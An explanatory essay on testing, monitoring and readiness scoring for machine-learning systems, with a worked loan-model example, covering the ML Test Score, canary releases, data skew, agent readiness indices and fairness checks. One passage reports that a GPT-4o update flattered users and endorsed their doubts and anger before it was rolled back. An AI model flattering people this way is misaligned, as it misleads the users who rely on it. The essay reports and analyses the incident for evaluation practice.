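For instance, the loan model gives a score of 0.12 to an applicant who earns $60,000 and has few debts. Before using the income, the model subtracts the average of $50,000 and divides by the standard deviation of $25,000, so the engineer expects to see 0.4. The tool shows −2.0 instead, because a form sent the income in thousands of dollars, as 60, and the model treated the applicant as having almost no income.

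This kind of inspection works well for simple calculations and numerical errors. But it explains only one case and doesn't show how many other applicants the form has affected. In a deep network it may not explain even that case, because an engineer can see millions of intermediate values without knowing what they mean.

### Canary releases

A model that passes every offline check can still fail on a real server with today's users. Infra 6 therefore requires a canary release, in which the team gives the new model a small share of traffic and gradually increases that share if all goes well.

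Breck and colleagues describe a recurring fault that begins when engineers replace a basic operation in the machine learning library, Op0.1, with a faster version, Op0.2. The next model they train requires Op0.2, but they update the production server less often, so it still has only Op0.1 and cannot load the model, even if the model's predictions are excellent. The simplest protection is to load every new model into the exact server program now in production and run it on some real inputs before it receives any traffic.

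Many companies add shadow testing in between. The new model receives copies of live requests and its predictions are recorded, but users see only the old model's predictions. Uber's *Raising the Bar on ML Model Deployment Safety* describes this as a default safeguard when the company retrains models. Uber then sends the new model a small share of traffic and automatically restores the old version if errors, response times or processor use exceed their limits.

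A canary release catches crashes quickly but is much less sensitive to small losses of quality. In a separate account of its automatic rollouts, Uber calculated how many users it would need to rule out a drop of more than 3% with 90% confidence. For a measure with an average of about 0.8, it needed roughly 18,000, counting both the people who get the change and those who don't. If the two groups are equal, 9,000 people must get the change, which takes nine days when the canary release reaches 1,000 new users a day. If a team increases the traffic after an hour, it has checked little more than that the model runs.

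Testing a model on more users does not help if the team measures the wrong thing. In April 2025 OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT, that flattered users and endorsed their doubts and anger. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) reports that the offline evaluations had generally looked good and that a small A/B test indicated that users liked the new model. Some expert testers had felt that its behaviour was slightly off, but OpenAI released the update because of the positive results. None of the evaluations it used to approve releases measured flattery.

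Canary releases also find faults late, usually long after the engineering decision that caused them, as Breck and colleagues point out. An engineer may have switched to Op0.2 weeks before the first model that needs it reaches the server. By then the team has paid for the training, other people have built on the change, and someone has to work out which of many changes caused the fault. An integration test that trained a tiny model and loaded it into the production server program would have found the mismatch on the day of the change.

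In its first week, a canary release at a bank can reveal that a new model crashes, responds slowly or suddenly approves 90% of applicants. If the model approves a normal share of applicants but chooses the wrong ones, the bank will need longer to find out, because bad loans take time to default.

### Rolling back

Infra 7 requires a quick and safe way to return to an earlier model. Breck and colleagues advise operators to practise this under normal conditions, since they will need it in an emergency. OpenAI first changed GPT-4o's standing instructions late on a Sunday night to reduce the harm, and began a full rollback the next day. The rollback took about 24 hours because the company wanted to keep the service stable and avoid causing new problems.

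A restored model has to work with the rest of the system, so keeping a copy of the old model is not enough. If the bank has deleted a feature that only the old model used, the restored model gets a blank input. If the bank also changed its decision threshold for the new model, it has to restore the earlier threshold. A practice rollback exposes both mistakes when they do little damage.

### Changes in other people's systems

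The first monitoring test, Monitor 1, requires that the team hear about changes in the systems that supply its data. Breck and colleagues tell teams to subscribe to the announcements of every system they depend on, read them, and make sure the owners of those systems know who uses the data.

A failure at Cloudflare, which carries traffic for many websites, shows how obscure such a change can be. Cloudflare uses a machine learning model to score how likely each request is to come from a bot. Every few minutes, a database query produces a file listing the model's features, and the company sends it to its whole network. On November 18, 2025, according to Cloudflare (2025), engineers changed the database's permissions, and the query began to return duplicate rows. The model normally used about 60 features, and the software had room for 200. The duplicates pushed the new file past that limit and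 the software crashed, so visitors to many websites saw an error page.

Customers on an older version of Cloudflare's software saw no errors, but every request received a bot score of zero, so websites with rules to block bots would have turned away many real people. The network kept recovering and failing again because the query sometimes ran on parts of the database that engineers had not yet changed, and this led Cloudflare to suspect an attack at first. Traffic largely returned to normal about three hours after the failure began, when engineers restored an earlier copy of the file.

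A notice about database permissions might have meant nothing to the people who ran the bot model, so Monitor 1 alone gives little protection. A rule that the file must contain about 60 features, all different, would have stopped the faulty file. Releasing each file to a few machines first would have limited the damage, but it would also have delayed updates that Cloudflare sends out fast to keep up with new kinds of attack.

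### Data rules and alerts that fire too often

Monitor 2 checks the training data and the live inputs against the schema from Data 1, and alerts the team when either departs from it. The hard part is deciding how large a departure should trigger an alert.

Suppose the bank has 150 features and checks each one daily, with limits loose enough that a healthy feature triggers a false alert on only one day in a hundred. The engineers would still receive an average of 1.5 false alerts a day. If the checks are independent, at least one false alert occurs on 78% of days. If a real fault occurs once a month, the engineers receive about 45 false alerts for each true one.

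Baylor and colleagues found that users tend to switch off data checks that raise too many mistaken alerts or are hard to understand. They therefore preferred alerts with a plain explanation, such as a value outside its permitted range, to a message that the statistical distance between two distributions is too large. Better statistics can also raise precision, the share of alerts that point to a real problem. In a case study at a large technology company, the method in *Automatic and Precise Data Validation for Machine Learning* (Shankar, Fawaz and colleagues, 2023) had on average 2.1 times the precision of an earlier one. An improvement of that size would raise precision at the bank from about 2% to under 5%, so the engineers would also have to check fewer features or wait until a problem had lasted several days.

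### Training/serving skew

Training/serving skew is a difference between the feature values computed in training and those computed when the model is in use. It arises because teams often write the same calculation twice, since training code has to be flexible enough for experiments and serving code has to be fast. A new feature can also cause skew, because engineers usually reconstruct its past values with separate code.

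The Monitor 3 test checks for skew between training and serving. The most direct way to do this is to save a sample of live requests, each with an identifier and the feature values the model received, and compare those values with the ones the training code computes for the same requests. The values should match exactly. Suppose the bank compares two features for four applications.

| Application | Income, serving log | Income, training data | Months since last missed payment, serving log | Months since last missed payment, training data |
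|---|---|---|---|---|
| 101 | $52,000 | $52,000 | 14 | 14 |
| 102 | $38,000 | $38,000 | 0 | 120 |
| 103 | $61,000 | $61,000 | 3 | 3 |
| 104 | $45,000 | $45,000 | 0 | 120 |

Applicants 102 and 104 have never missed a payment. For months since the last missed payment, the training code gives them 120, the maximum it allows, but the serving code gives them zero. The model has learned that zero means a payment missed this month, so it scores some of the bank's most reliable applicants as if they had just missed one. Validation does not catch this or other bugs in feature code.

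Breck and colleagues recommend tracking how many features show skew and, for each skewed feature, how many examples it affects. If 6,200 of 10,000 logged applicants have never missed a payment, one feature is skewed in 62% of examples.

A team that cannot match individual requests can compare summary statistics. If the other 3,800 applicants last missed a payment 20 months ago on average, the mean is 82 months in the training data and 7.6 in the serving log, an obvious difference. But if a faulty program gives each applicant the previous applicant's income, nearly every income is wrong while the mean, range and shape of the distribution hardly change, so only comparing individual requests would reveal the bug.

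The results of summary checks also depend heavily on the limit chosen. Google Cloud's *The ML.VALIDATE_DATA_SKEW function* describes a check that compares training data with live data. For categorical features, it measures the largest difference in any value's share by default, with a limit of 0.3. If 40% of the loans in the training data are for cars but only 15% of live applications are, the difference is 0.25 and the check raises no alert. This default can therefore miss a serious fault, whereas the 0.01 limit in TensorFlow's guide was far too strict for a small system.

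Skew caused production problems for a wide range of the teams Breck and colleagues interviewed. Google Play compared a day's serving logs with the same day's training data and found a few features that were always present in training and always missing from the logs. Baylor and colleagues report that fixing this raised the app installation rate on the store's main page by 2% in an A/B test. Their platform prevents one form of skew by saving the data transformations as part of the model, so that training and serving use the same code.

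### Old models, broken numbers and slow servers

In Monitor 4, the curve of quality against age from Model 4 determines when a model is too old. Breck and colleagues recommend recording the model's age at each stage of the pipeline as well as in production. If last night's training finished normally but the served model is nine days old, the delay must come after training. Perhaps the release gate has rejected every new model for nine days. A gate that blocks bad models also keeps the old one in service, so the bank needs this alert to notice when that model has become too old.

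Other parts of a system go out of date too. A feature based on the 100 most popular apps is only as current as the table that lists them. If a team rarely retrains a model, the one engineer who knows how may leave, and written instructions also become outdated.

Monitor 5 checks for numerical errors during training. If a model gives a probability of exactly zero to something that then happens, its log-loss is infinite. Further calculations can turn infinities into NaN ("not a number"), the result a computer returns for undefined operations such as 0/0. Almost any calculation with a NaN gives another NaN, so a single one can soon ruin every weight. Breck and colleagues therefore want an alert at the first occurrence, while engineers can still see where it began. They also suggest limits on the size of the weights and on the share of ReLU units in a layer that return zero. A ReLU unit is a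 part of a neural network that outputs zero for any negative input, and one that always outputs zero has stopped learning. *Demystifying the Silence of Correctness Bugs in PyTorch Compiler* (2026) describes TrainCheck, a tool that works out rules like these automatically and uses them to detect training errors that would otherwise raise no alarm.

Monitor 6 covers training speed, response time, the number of requests a server can handle and memory use. Here too a team needs two limits, one on the change from the last version and one that stays fixed. If the bank's response time starts at 100 milliseconds and rises by 2% a week, it will double in 35 weeks. A rule that allows each version to be at most 5% slower than the last will never raise an alert, but a fixed limit of 150 milliseconds would raise an alert in week 21.

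### Quality on live data

Validation data are always older than the requests a model is now receiving, so Monitor 7 tests whether predictions are still good on live data. When labels arrive late, as in lending, Breck and colleagues suggest asking people to label a sample of recent inputs. People can label photographs this way, but they can't tell from a loan application whether the applicant will repay.

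The ML Test Score also suggests checking for statistical bias, meaning poor calibration, both overall and on slices. A model can have no overall bias and still be useless, for example if it gives every applicant the average repayment rate. The check also needs outcomes, so a bank cannot run it on this month's loans, but it can track the average score immediately. If that falls from 0.80 to 0.72 in a month, the engineers have to find out whether the applicants have changed or something has broken.

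An average can also hide a serious problem for some users. In August and September 2025, three overlapping bugs made Claude's answers worse. InfoQ's *Anthropic Reveals Three Infrastructure Bugs behind Claude Performance Issues* (2025) reports that one of them sent 16% of Sonnet 4 requests to the wrong servers in its worst hour. If the misrouted requests had received answers 10% worse, the average would have fallen by only 1.6%. The bugs also produced different symptoms on different kinds of hardware, so users' complaints did not indicate a single cause. Measuring quality separately for each type of server would have made such faults easier to see.

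With loans, a fault that leaves the average score unchanged can last much longer. If the bank receives 1,000 applications a week and learns nothing about repayment for a year, the model will score 52,000 applications before the first outcomes arrive. The bank can shorten the wait by watching for missed payments in the first few months, although many borrowers who eventually default pay on time at first.

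## How readiness is scored

Breck and colleagues reduce the results of the ML Test Score's 28 tests to a number between 0 and 7, to give managers one result to consider when deciding whether to launch a model. A test earns nothing if nobody has run it, half a point if someone has run it by hand and documented and circulated the results, and a full point if a system runs it automatically and repeatedly. The team adds up the points in each of the four sections, and the lowest of the four sums is the final score.

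| Final score | Interpretation |
|---|---|
| 0 | a research project more than a production system |
| above 0, up to 1 | some testing, but there may be serious holes in reliability |
| above 1, up to 2 | a first pass at basic production work, which may need more investment |
| above 2, up to 3 | reasonably tested, though the team may be able to automate more |
| above 3, up to 5 | strong automated testing and monitoring, fit for mission-critical systems |
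| above 5 | exceptional automated testing and monitoring |

The 2016 version by Breck and colleagues gave one point for running a test manually and a second for automating it, so the highest possible score was 14. As in 2017, the final score was the lowest section score. Halving the 2016 bands gives the 2017 bands, except that no 2016 band covered a score of 11, because the second-highest band ended at 10 and the highest began at 12. The equivalent score in 2017, 5.5, is in the top band.

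All tests carry the same weight because Breck and colleagues expected teams to have different priorities. The final score is the lowest of the four section sums because they consider every section important and wanted teams to attend to each. These choices don't fit perfectly, since part of the argument for equal weights is that implementing any test will raise the score, when it is certain to raise only the sum for its own section. If monitoring is the weakest section, only monitoring tests can raise the final score. Breck and colleagues acknowledge that using the minimum makes individual effort less visible, and in 2017 it was too early to know how that would affect adoption.

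### Points for running a test

A team earns points for running a test, whatever the result. In the invented batch of loan applications described earlier, three of four features violated the bank's schema, but the bank would still earn a full point for Monitor 2 because the check ran automatically. Suppose an analyst also tests the model on past loans that borrowers repaid and finds that it would have refused 30% of the borrowers under 25 but only 15% of the older ones. If the analyst writes this up and circulates the report, the bank earns half a point for the inclusion test, the same as if the analyst had found no difference.

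Breck and colleagues tell teams to fix the system when an assertion turns out to be false, but a team that ignores this advice keeps its points. Scoring this way is arguably reasonable, because the score is meant to get more teams testing, and teams that lost points for finding faults would have a reason not to look. But it also means that the score measures a team's testing habits, and a team with a bad model can still score high.

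The score is not a very good measure of automation either. A team that runs all 28 tests once by hand gets 3.5 points in every section and therefore 3.5 overall, which falls in the band for strong automated testing. The rule also sets no expiry date for manual results.

Other tools score the results themselves. The testing rules in mllint, a program by van Oort and colleagues, count how many of a project's tests passed and how much of its code they cover. Uber's *Model Excellence Scores* converts indicators such as data quality into percentages or numbers between 0 and 1, so engineers can combine them and compare systems. Such a score falls when the data get worse, even if the team keeps running the same checks.

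### What the minimum catches and what it misses

The table shows what happens to the final score when a team adds or omits particular tests.

| Tests the team has run | Data | Model | Infrastructure | Monitoring | Final score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| a typical mixture, without the inclusion test | 4.5 | 3 | 5 | 2 | 2 |
| the same, plus an automated inclusion test | 4.5 | 4 | 5 | 2 | 2 |
| the same mixture, plus one more automated monitoring test | 4.5 | 3 | 5 | 3 | 3 |
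| everything automated except inclusion | 7 | 6 | 7 | 7 | 6 |
| everything automated except inclusion and slices | 7 | 5 | 7 | 7 | 5 |

In the first row, the minimum works as intended. The team has good infrastructure but barely monitors the running system, so it scores 2. Averaging the four sums would give 3.6 and put the team in the mission-critical band.

In the second row, the final score stays at 2 even though automating the inclusion test could take weeks. An engineer who wanted to raise the score would automate a monitoring test instead, perhaps an alert for numerical errors, and move the team up a band.

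A team that has automated everything except the inclusion test scores 6, which is in the top band. If it has also never measured quality on slices, it scores 5, which is still in the band for mission-critical systems, but it would not know whether its model works equally well for different regions or groups of people.

The minimum doesn't catch this because it applies only between sections. Within a section, points are added together without regard to how dangerous it is to skip a particular test, so the model section's tests for code review, tuning, staleness and so on can make up for the two missing ones. A team can skip one test in every section, four in all, and still reach the top band, or skip three in every section, 12 of the 28, and still reach the mission-critical band.

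Taking the minimum over all 28 tests would close this gap, but then a single omission would reduce the score to zero. When Breck and colleagues surveyed teams at Google, at most 80% had implemented any given test, so at least a fifth of the teams would have scored zero, and probably far more. A score that is zero for almost everyone can't show progress, and the rubric was meant to help teams improve step by step. It would be better to require a few tests for each band and add up the scores on the rest.

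### Booking.com's gaps and levels

The travel company Booking.com gives each machine learning system a quality score from 0 to 100 and a maturity level from 1 to 5 (Castelli, Chouliaras and Goldenberg, 2025, *Maturity Framework for Enhancing Machine Learning Quality*).

The framework has 25 items under seven headings, such as robustness and responsibility. Fourteen items have a minimal and a full requirement, and the other eleven have only a full one. For testability, for example, the minimal requirement is that automated tests cover 20% of the code, and the full requirement is 80%. A system that meets the full requirement has a gap of 0 on that item, one that meets only the minimal requirement has a gap of 1, and one that meets neither has a gap of 2. The quality score is

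Q = 100 × (1 − *G* / 2*N*), rounded down,

where *G* is the sum of the gaps and *N* is the number of items. With 25 items the gaps can add up to at most 50, so a small gap costs 2 points and a large gap costs 4.

Fairness is one of the items with only a full requirement, which is met if someone has checked the system for undesired biases and found none. Unlike in the ML Test Score, running the check is not enough. But a system that fails only this item has a gap of 2 out of 50, so its Q is still a nearly perfect 96.

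Unlike the quality score (Q), the maturity level depends on meeting every requirement for that level, so a high score elsewhere can't make up for a gap. The framework requires the fairness check at all five levels, so a system that fails only that check has a Q of 96 but doesn't qualify even for level 1. A system whose only gap is that it costs more to run than it earns also has a Q of 96, but it can reach level 4 because Booking.com requires profitability only at level 5. Only the maturity level reflects that the fairness gap is more serious.

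The two results can differ widely. In the paper's sample report, a system has a quality score of 84 but a maturity level of 1, because its code has no unit tests and level 2 requires some. Five other gaps would keep it from reaching higher levels, such as having no way to restore an earlier version of the model.

The level a system must reach depends on its importance to the business. An experiment needs level 1, an ordinary production system level 3 and a critical one level 5. A production system is critical if it receives more requests than about two thirds of the others, if more than four teams or products depend on it, if it brings in over 1% of yearly revenue, or if it is strategically important. These criteria do not include harm to the people affected. The fairness item applies at every level anyway, but the framework requires explainable predictions only from level 4. If a lender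 copied these rules, a small loan model could meet the standard for its class even if it could not explain any of its refusals.

### Automating the assessment

Booking.com has hundreds of machine learning systems in production, too many for a committee to assess by hand. At first, teams filled in a survey and reviewers identified the gaps. The company then built a registry that stores each system's test results, training pipeline, code location and documentation. Once a month, a program reads the registry, identifies the gaps and writes a report with instructions for closing them. Department heads receive a summary that compares their systems with the company average.

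According to Castelli and colleagues, only readability and modularity still need a human reviewer, since someone has to read the code. The program relies on the registry for every other item. This works well for facts such as test coverage or how often a pipeline failed, but less well for fairness, because the registry can record that somebody checked for bias without showing whether the check was any good.

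Teams objected that some of the requirements were arbitrary or too strict. To justify many of its limits, the company based them on the distribution of its own systems or on industry standards, but it also relaxed the framework and kept only what it considered most necessary at each level. The published requirements are not entirely consistent, since test coverage for a full pass is 80% in the main table but 50% in the sample report. A system with 60% coverage would have a gap only under the 80% requirement, so anyone who compares scores from different years has to know which limits applied.

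Castelli and colleagues report that over the two-year rollout the typical quality score rose steadily, very low scores became less common, and more systems met the requirements on almost every item. Assessors also found neglected systems that nobody retrained. When the company tested several of these against cheap, simple alternatives, most did no better, and it removed dozens of systems it had thought valuable. One team cut the training time of a critical model from seven hours to under one without reducing its accuracy.

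These benefits are real and may be the best argument for scoring ML systems at all, but they don't show how much the score itself contributed. The paper has no comparison group, it tracks the progress of systems in a voluntary programme, and the company introduced better tools for testing, monitoring and version control during the same two years. Managers were also watching the scores, which gave teams a reason to raise their scores as well as the quality of their systems.

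### A score that ignores what nobody measured

Systems built on language models have prompted new scores. Maiorano (2026), in *LLM Readiness Harness*, combines six measures, each between 0 and 1. They cover whether the system completed its task, whether it complied with policy, whether its answers stick to the documents it was given, whether it found the right documents, what it cost and how fast it responded. The score is a weighted average,

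R = Σ *w*ᵢ*m*ᵢ / Σ *w*ᵢ,

where *m*ᵢ is the value of a measure and *w*ᵢ its weight. Both sums include only the measures that are present. There are three sets of weights, for teams that care most about cost, risk or speed. Policy compliance has a weight of 0.25 in the set for risk and 0.15 in the set for speed.

Suppose the bank builds an assistant to answer customers' questions about loans, then scores it with the weights for risk. All the values are invented.

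| Measure | Weight | Value | Weight × value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Task completed | 0.15 | 0.90 | 0.135 |
| Policy compliance | 0.25 | 0.95 | 0.238 |
| Answers stick to the documents | 0.20 | 0.50 | 0.100 |
| Right documents found | 0.15 | 0.80 | 0.120 |
| Cost | 0.10 | 0.90 | 0.090 |
| Speed | 0.15 | 0.85 | 0.128 |
| **Total** | **1.00** | | **0.81** |

The third value is so low because the assistant often makes things up. If the bank stops measuring how often this happens, the remaining values add up to 0.71 and the remaining weights to 0.80, so the score rises to 0.89. The formula has no penalty for a missing measure, so leaving one out raises the score if its value is below the overall score and lowers it if its value is above.

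The rule makes sense because some measures don't apply to some systems. A program that sorts support tickets shouldn't lose points because it never searches for documents. Maiorano also lists the missing measures next to the score. But the formula treats a measure that doesn't apply the same as one that failed to run. In the experiments, a measure of whether answers were relevant to the question returned no value in any run, and the scores were calculated without it.

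A system that breaks a policy rule, for example by asking a customer for a password, can't pass the automatic release check, however high its average score. Maiorano tested this by deliberately damaging the instructions given to a language model that sorts support tickets. One variant removed important safety rules, and another shifted how the model sorted tickets. The second is called the "bias" variant, but the name does not refer to bias against groups of people. The release check rejected both variants on both sets of tickets.

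In one of these four cases, the damaged version completed slightly more tickets than the original, 30.0% against 26.7%, while its policy compliance fell from 96.7% to 88.3%. Averaging the two scores would have let the gain offset part of the loss. In another case, compliance fell only from 93.3% to 91.5%, a drop of about one ticket in 60. The experiment included no harmless changes, so it doesn't show how often the check would reject a good version. An absolute ban on policy violations would have blocked even the undamaged instructions, which broke policy on about two of 60 customer tickets. The check instead limited how much worse each variant could do than the undamaged version.

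None of the six measures here compares the language model with a simpler one, as the ML Test Score does in its Model 5 test, so the score can't show a gap that appeared in the same experiments. A simple classifier based on word frequencies sorted 88% of the IT tickets correctly, and the language model about 40%. The classifier had learned from labelled tickets and the language model had only its instructions, but that difference would hardly matter to a company choosing between them.

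### A geometric mean with hard blocks

Bousetouane (2026), in *Stop Shipping AI Agents on Faith*, proposes a stricter score for AI agents, language-model systems that use tools and act for a user. This score, the ProofAgent Index, rates an agent from 0 to 100 on four dimensions. Evaluation covers the agent's behaviour in adversarial tests, and Context covers the quality of its instructions, documents and tool descriptions. Compliance covers evidence that the agent meets the applicable rules, and Governance covers matters such as who owns it, who approved it and how to roll it back.

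The index is the geometric mean of the four ratings, which with equal weights is the fourth root of their product. This penalises a low rating more than an ordinary average does. An agent rated 90 on three dimensions and 20 on the fourth has an average of 72.5 but a geometric mean of 61.8. An agent needs 65 to be "ready with caveats" and 85 to be "ready", so this one would qualify for release under the average but not under the geometric mean.

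The geometric mean penalizes a low rating only slightly unless that rating is very low. One agent in the paper's data has ratings of 52, 92, 92 and 93, which give an average of 82.3 and a geometric mean of 80.0. Under the index, the agent counts as ready with caveats, but it then failed its final test.

Bousetouane uses hard blocks for the worst problems, such as a critical safety failure, prohibited use or missing evidence of mandatory compliance. A hard block caps the index at 64, just below the minimum for release, whatever the other ratings are. A cap also blocks an agent's release if a whole dimension lacks sufficient evidence, so skipping an assessment would not help the bank's assistant.

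A capped score can stay at 64 while engineers fix one problem after another. The software therefore also reports the uncapped score, so they can see whether a blocked agent is improving, and identifies the finding that caused the block.

### Which rules let a strength hide a gap

The rules' results differ most when a system is strong in three areas and weak or unmeasured in the fourth. In the table, each area has a rating from 0 to 100.

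| Rule | Ratings of 90, 90, 90 and 20 | Ratings of 90, 90 and 90, with one area not measured |
|---|---|---|
| average of the areas measured | 72.5 | 90 |
| average, with a missing area counted as zero | 72.5 | 67.5 |
| geometric mean, with a cap for missing evidence | 61.8 | blocked |
| minimum, with a missing area counted as zero | 20 | 0 |

Any average lets a high score on one item offset a low score on another, and each low score matters less as more items are included. Booking.com's quality score has this weakness, as does the sum within each section of the ML Test Score. The geometric mean reduces the problem but doesn't remove it. Taking the minimum across areas prevents one area from offsetting another, but high scores can still offset low ones within an area if its rating is a sum or an average.

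A rubric can fully protect a particular item only by requiring every system to meet it. Booking.com's maturity levels and the ProofAgent Index's hard blocks both do this, but someone still has to decide which items to require. None of the hard blocks that Bousetouane names covers differences between groups, so an agent that treated groups unequally would be stopped only if the difference also counted as, say, a compliance failure.

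A team can also skip the combined score and require every measure to meet its own limit. Ahuja (2026), in *The Checking Problem*, tested language models this way on six kinds of financial paperwork, such as checking names against a list or reconciling accounts. To pass, a configuration had to be at least 99% accurate, give the same answer each time, cite passages that exist and express more confidence in its right answers than in its wrong ones. Of 72 configurations, 57 got everything right in a single demonstration, but only 32 met the full standard. Of the 25 that passed the demonstration but failed the standard, three met the accuracy requirement and failed because they gave different answers to identical questions, which an accuracy score would not reveal.

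Missing measurements weaken this rule as well. Two summaries of the same document never use the same words, so Ahuja could not test whether summaries were reproducible and judged them on the other three criteria. Ahuja acknowledges that this made the results for summaries more favorable. The limits are one practitioner's view of what a regulated firm needs.

### Whether any score predicts failures

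A readiness score helps a team decide whether to launch only if low-scoring systems fail more often than high-scoring ones. There is very little evidence that this is true of the ML Test Score. Breck and colleagues write that they calibrated the score bands on a number of Google's systems and that the results generally matched other qualitative impressions of those systems. This is a sensible check for a new scale, but the people who formed the impressions may have valued the same practices that the rubric rewards. Breck and colleagues also report that a hypothetical system built on TFX, Google's pipeline platform, would score as "reasonably tested" if the team followed the standard recommendations. This shows that a good platform raises the score, but it doesn't show whether the platform prevents failures, and in 2017 there were no measurements of real systems on it.

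Castelli and colleagues found that old systems at Booking.com with low scores kept losing business value, while systems with high scores held theirs. But two of the 25 items are whether an experiment has confirmed the system's effect and whether it earns more than it costs. A system that has lost its value is likely to fail these items, so part of the relationship comes from how the score is defined. Neglect could also cause both the low score and the decline.

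The ProofAgent Index has the most explicit validation. Bousetouane built 12 versions of an agent by combining two fields, healthcare and finance, with three language models and either a poor or a good operating context. Each version's index came from 25 turns of adversarial conversation. A further 10 turns with different traps then determined whether the version passed, and four of the 12 did.

The paper reports an AUC (area under the ROC curve) of 0.98. This is the chance that a randomly chosen version that passed has a higher index than a randomly chosen one that failed, with ties counted as half. Four passes and eight failures make 32 pairs. The version that passed has the higher index in 31 of them and ties in the other, so the AUC is 31.5 / 32, or 0.98. A score unrelated to the outcome would have an AUC of about 0.5.

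This is much weaker evidence than it appears from the number. Bousetouane is affiliated with ProofAgent.ai, which makes the software behind the index. The same software set the traps and judged the answers in both rounds, so the result shows that agents that do badly on some of its traps tend to do badly on others. No real customers were using any of the agents.

The published ratings also undermine the case for combining the four dimensions. Every version that failed had an Evaluation rating of about 52 or less, and every version that passed had at least 96, so Evaluation alone separates the two groups perfectly. The paper reports an AUC of only 0.80 for Evaluation, which doesn't match its own table. Taking the lowest of the four ratings, a rule like the ML Test Score's, also separates the groups perfectly. The hard blocks didn't change the order, because all six blocked versions already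 scored below 57 without the cap. Twelve versions are too few to show that the minimum is the better rule, but they provide no evidence that the more complicated index improves on it.

A larger experiment in the same paper, with 10,000 turns, does show that the operating context matters. The medium-sized model made errors in 49.8% of turns with the poor context and 0.5% with the good one. But the good context had better instructions, documents and guardrails as well as more complete governance records, so the experiment can't show whether the records themselves prevented any errors.

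The most convincing test of a readiness score comes from ordinary web applications. Khalid, Asif and colleagues (2026), in *ProdPilot*, check projects against 50 rules, such as keeping passwords out of the code. They trained a model on the outcomes of 684 real deployments rather than assuming that following more rules makes a deployment more likely to succeed. The model reached an AUC of 0.909 on projects not used in training. It predicts only whether an application can be deployed, which is much easier to observe than whether a loan model keeps making good decisions for years.

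The same method could test a rubric for machine learning. Researchers would record each system's score at launch and count its failures over the following years. Someone other than the scorers would decide what counts as a failure. The researchers would also have to check for unequal treatment of groups, since otherwise a model that wrongly refused thousands of young applicants could count as a success. Breck and colleagues published average results for 36 systems at Google but did not report any later failures of those systems.

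## What readiness rubrics ask about fairness

Model 7, the inclusion test, is the only one of the ML Test Score's 28 tests that mentions fairness. Three others can also reveal or limit differences between groups of people, although Breck and colleagues wrote them mainly for other problems. Model 6 measures quality on slices of the data, Data 4 can ban features such as age, and Monitor 7 compares live predictions with outcomes.

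### Quality on each slice

Model 6 requires a model to be good enough on every important slice, such as users in one country, people who rarely use the service, or films of one genre. Accuracy could rise by 1% overall while falling by 50% in one country. Breck and colleagues write that such a drop often comes from a fault in data collection that caused an important part of the training data to be lost or arrive late. One team they interviewed ran a global service and realised only when asked that it could not detect poor predictions in a single country. The team had relied heavily on its own experience of using the product, which does little to protect users who are very different from the team.

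Breck and colleagues suggest release tests that require, for example, an error below 5% on each slice and a change in error of less than 1% from the previous release. A team could apply the same thresholds to groups of people.

Because both limits apply to each slice separately, a model can meet them and still treat groups very unequally. Suppose a loan model makes the wrong decision for 1% of applicants under 25 and 1% of older ones. In each of the next four versions, the younger group's error rate rises by 0.9 percentage points, while the older group's stays the same. Every version passes, but by the fourth, younger applicants are 4.6 times as likely as older ones to get a wrong decision. Only a limit on the difference between the groups would catch this.

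An error rate also counts all mistakes equally. Suppose a lending model makes 40 mistakes in each of two groups of 1,000 applicants. In the first group, 36 of the mistakes are refusals of people who would have repaid, and 4 are loans to people who default. In the second group, those numbers are reversed. Both groups have an error rate of 4% and pass, though the model wrongly refuses nine times as many people in the first group.

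### From "implicit bias" to inclusion

In the 2016 version of the rubric, Breck and colleagues called the fairness test "Test the model for implicit bias". "Implicit bias" usually refers to attitudes that people hold without knowing it, but here it means a flaw in a model's behaviour. They treated it much like any other fault on a slice of the data, one that engineers could trace to a cause and fix. The only cause they gave as an example was training data with too little diversity. They didn't explain how to run the test.

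The 2017 version of the ML Test Score includes a test for "considerations of inclusion" and suggests two checks. A team can look for input features that correlate strongly with protected user categories, presumably characteristics such as sex and race. It can also split the model's predictions by group and see whether they differ materially.

Breck and colleagues illustrate the problem with a study of word embeddings by Bolukbasi and others. An embedding represents each word as a list of numbers learned from a large collection of text. Bolukbasi and others found striking associations between gender and occupation in an embedding trained on news articles. Even if these associations reflected the articles accurately, they may have been unsuitable for a model that makes predictions about people. A bank that used such an embedding to process applicants' job titles could bring information about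 sex into its loan model even if the model had no feature for sex.

They also list three remedies. Engineers can alter an embedding to remove differences along a protected dimension, adjust a finished model to reduce disproportionate losses for some groups, or collect more data about groups with too few examples.

Breck and colleagues describe asking a speech team about inclusion. The team confidently answered that its system couldn't be biased because it dealt only with sound waves, saying "we just get vectors of numbers". Breck and colleagues then asked whether the team had checked that the system worked well for speakers of African American Vernacular English, or had made sure that the people it hired to rate the results were diverse. After a long pause, the team agreed that it hadn't considered these questions and would address them.

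The team had confused the form of its data with the people the data came from. A recording has no field for race or region, but it does contain accents and dialects, and human raters may score unfamiliar speech less reliably. The case is good evidence that asking about fairness can help. However, the team changed its mind because of the follow-up questions, and the written test mentions neither dialects nor raters. A team that scored itself might have given the same confident answer without reconsidering it.

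### Why a ban on age is not enough

A ban on age as a feature is only one example of a rule a project can enforce under Data 4. The 2016 version didn't include this example and described unsuitable features as unreliable or too expensive. Even under the 2017 version, a team could earn the point by blocking only deprecated features, so the point doesn't show that anyone considered age.

A ban also doesn't guarantee equal results, because other features carry some of the same information. In this invented example, 1,000 people apply for a loan, and the model's scores depend mainly on whether an applicant has a short credit history.

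| | Under 25 | 25 or older |
|---|---|---|
| Applicants | 200 | 800 |
| Applicants with a short credit history | 120 | 120 |
| Of these, would repay | 96 (80%) | 60 (50%) |

A bank's model that cannot use age gives 240 similar applicants with a short history the same score, 0.65, because 156 of them would repay. The bank's threshold is 0.7, so it refuses all 240. If it lends to everyone else, it refuses 60% of all younger applicants and 15% of all older ones. A model that used age would have given the younger applicants with a short history a score of 0.80, and they would have got loans. In this example, the ban on using age hurts the people it was presumably meant to protect. With other numbers it could help them, so the bank has to measure the result.

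Testing whether a model is fair across age groups requires knowing the applicants' ages. A team that leaves age out of the model's inputs should therefore keep it in a separate file for testing, if the law permits.

Model 7's search for correlated features addresses part of this weakness. In the example, the correlation between being under 25 and having a short credit history is about 0.42, but Breck and colleagues don't say how strong a correlation has to be before a team should act. It also isn't obvious what the team should do, since credit history is one of the best reasons to approve or refuse a loan. Checking one feature at a time would also miss features that each correlate only weakly with age but can reveal it in combination.

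### Calibration on live data

In Monitor 7, "bias" means poor calibration. According to the 2016 version of this check, bias might also appear because the world had changed. Breck and colleagues added slices to the check in 2017.

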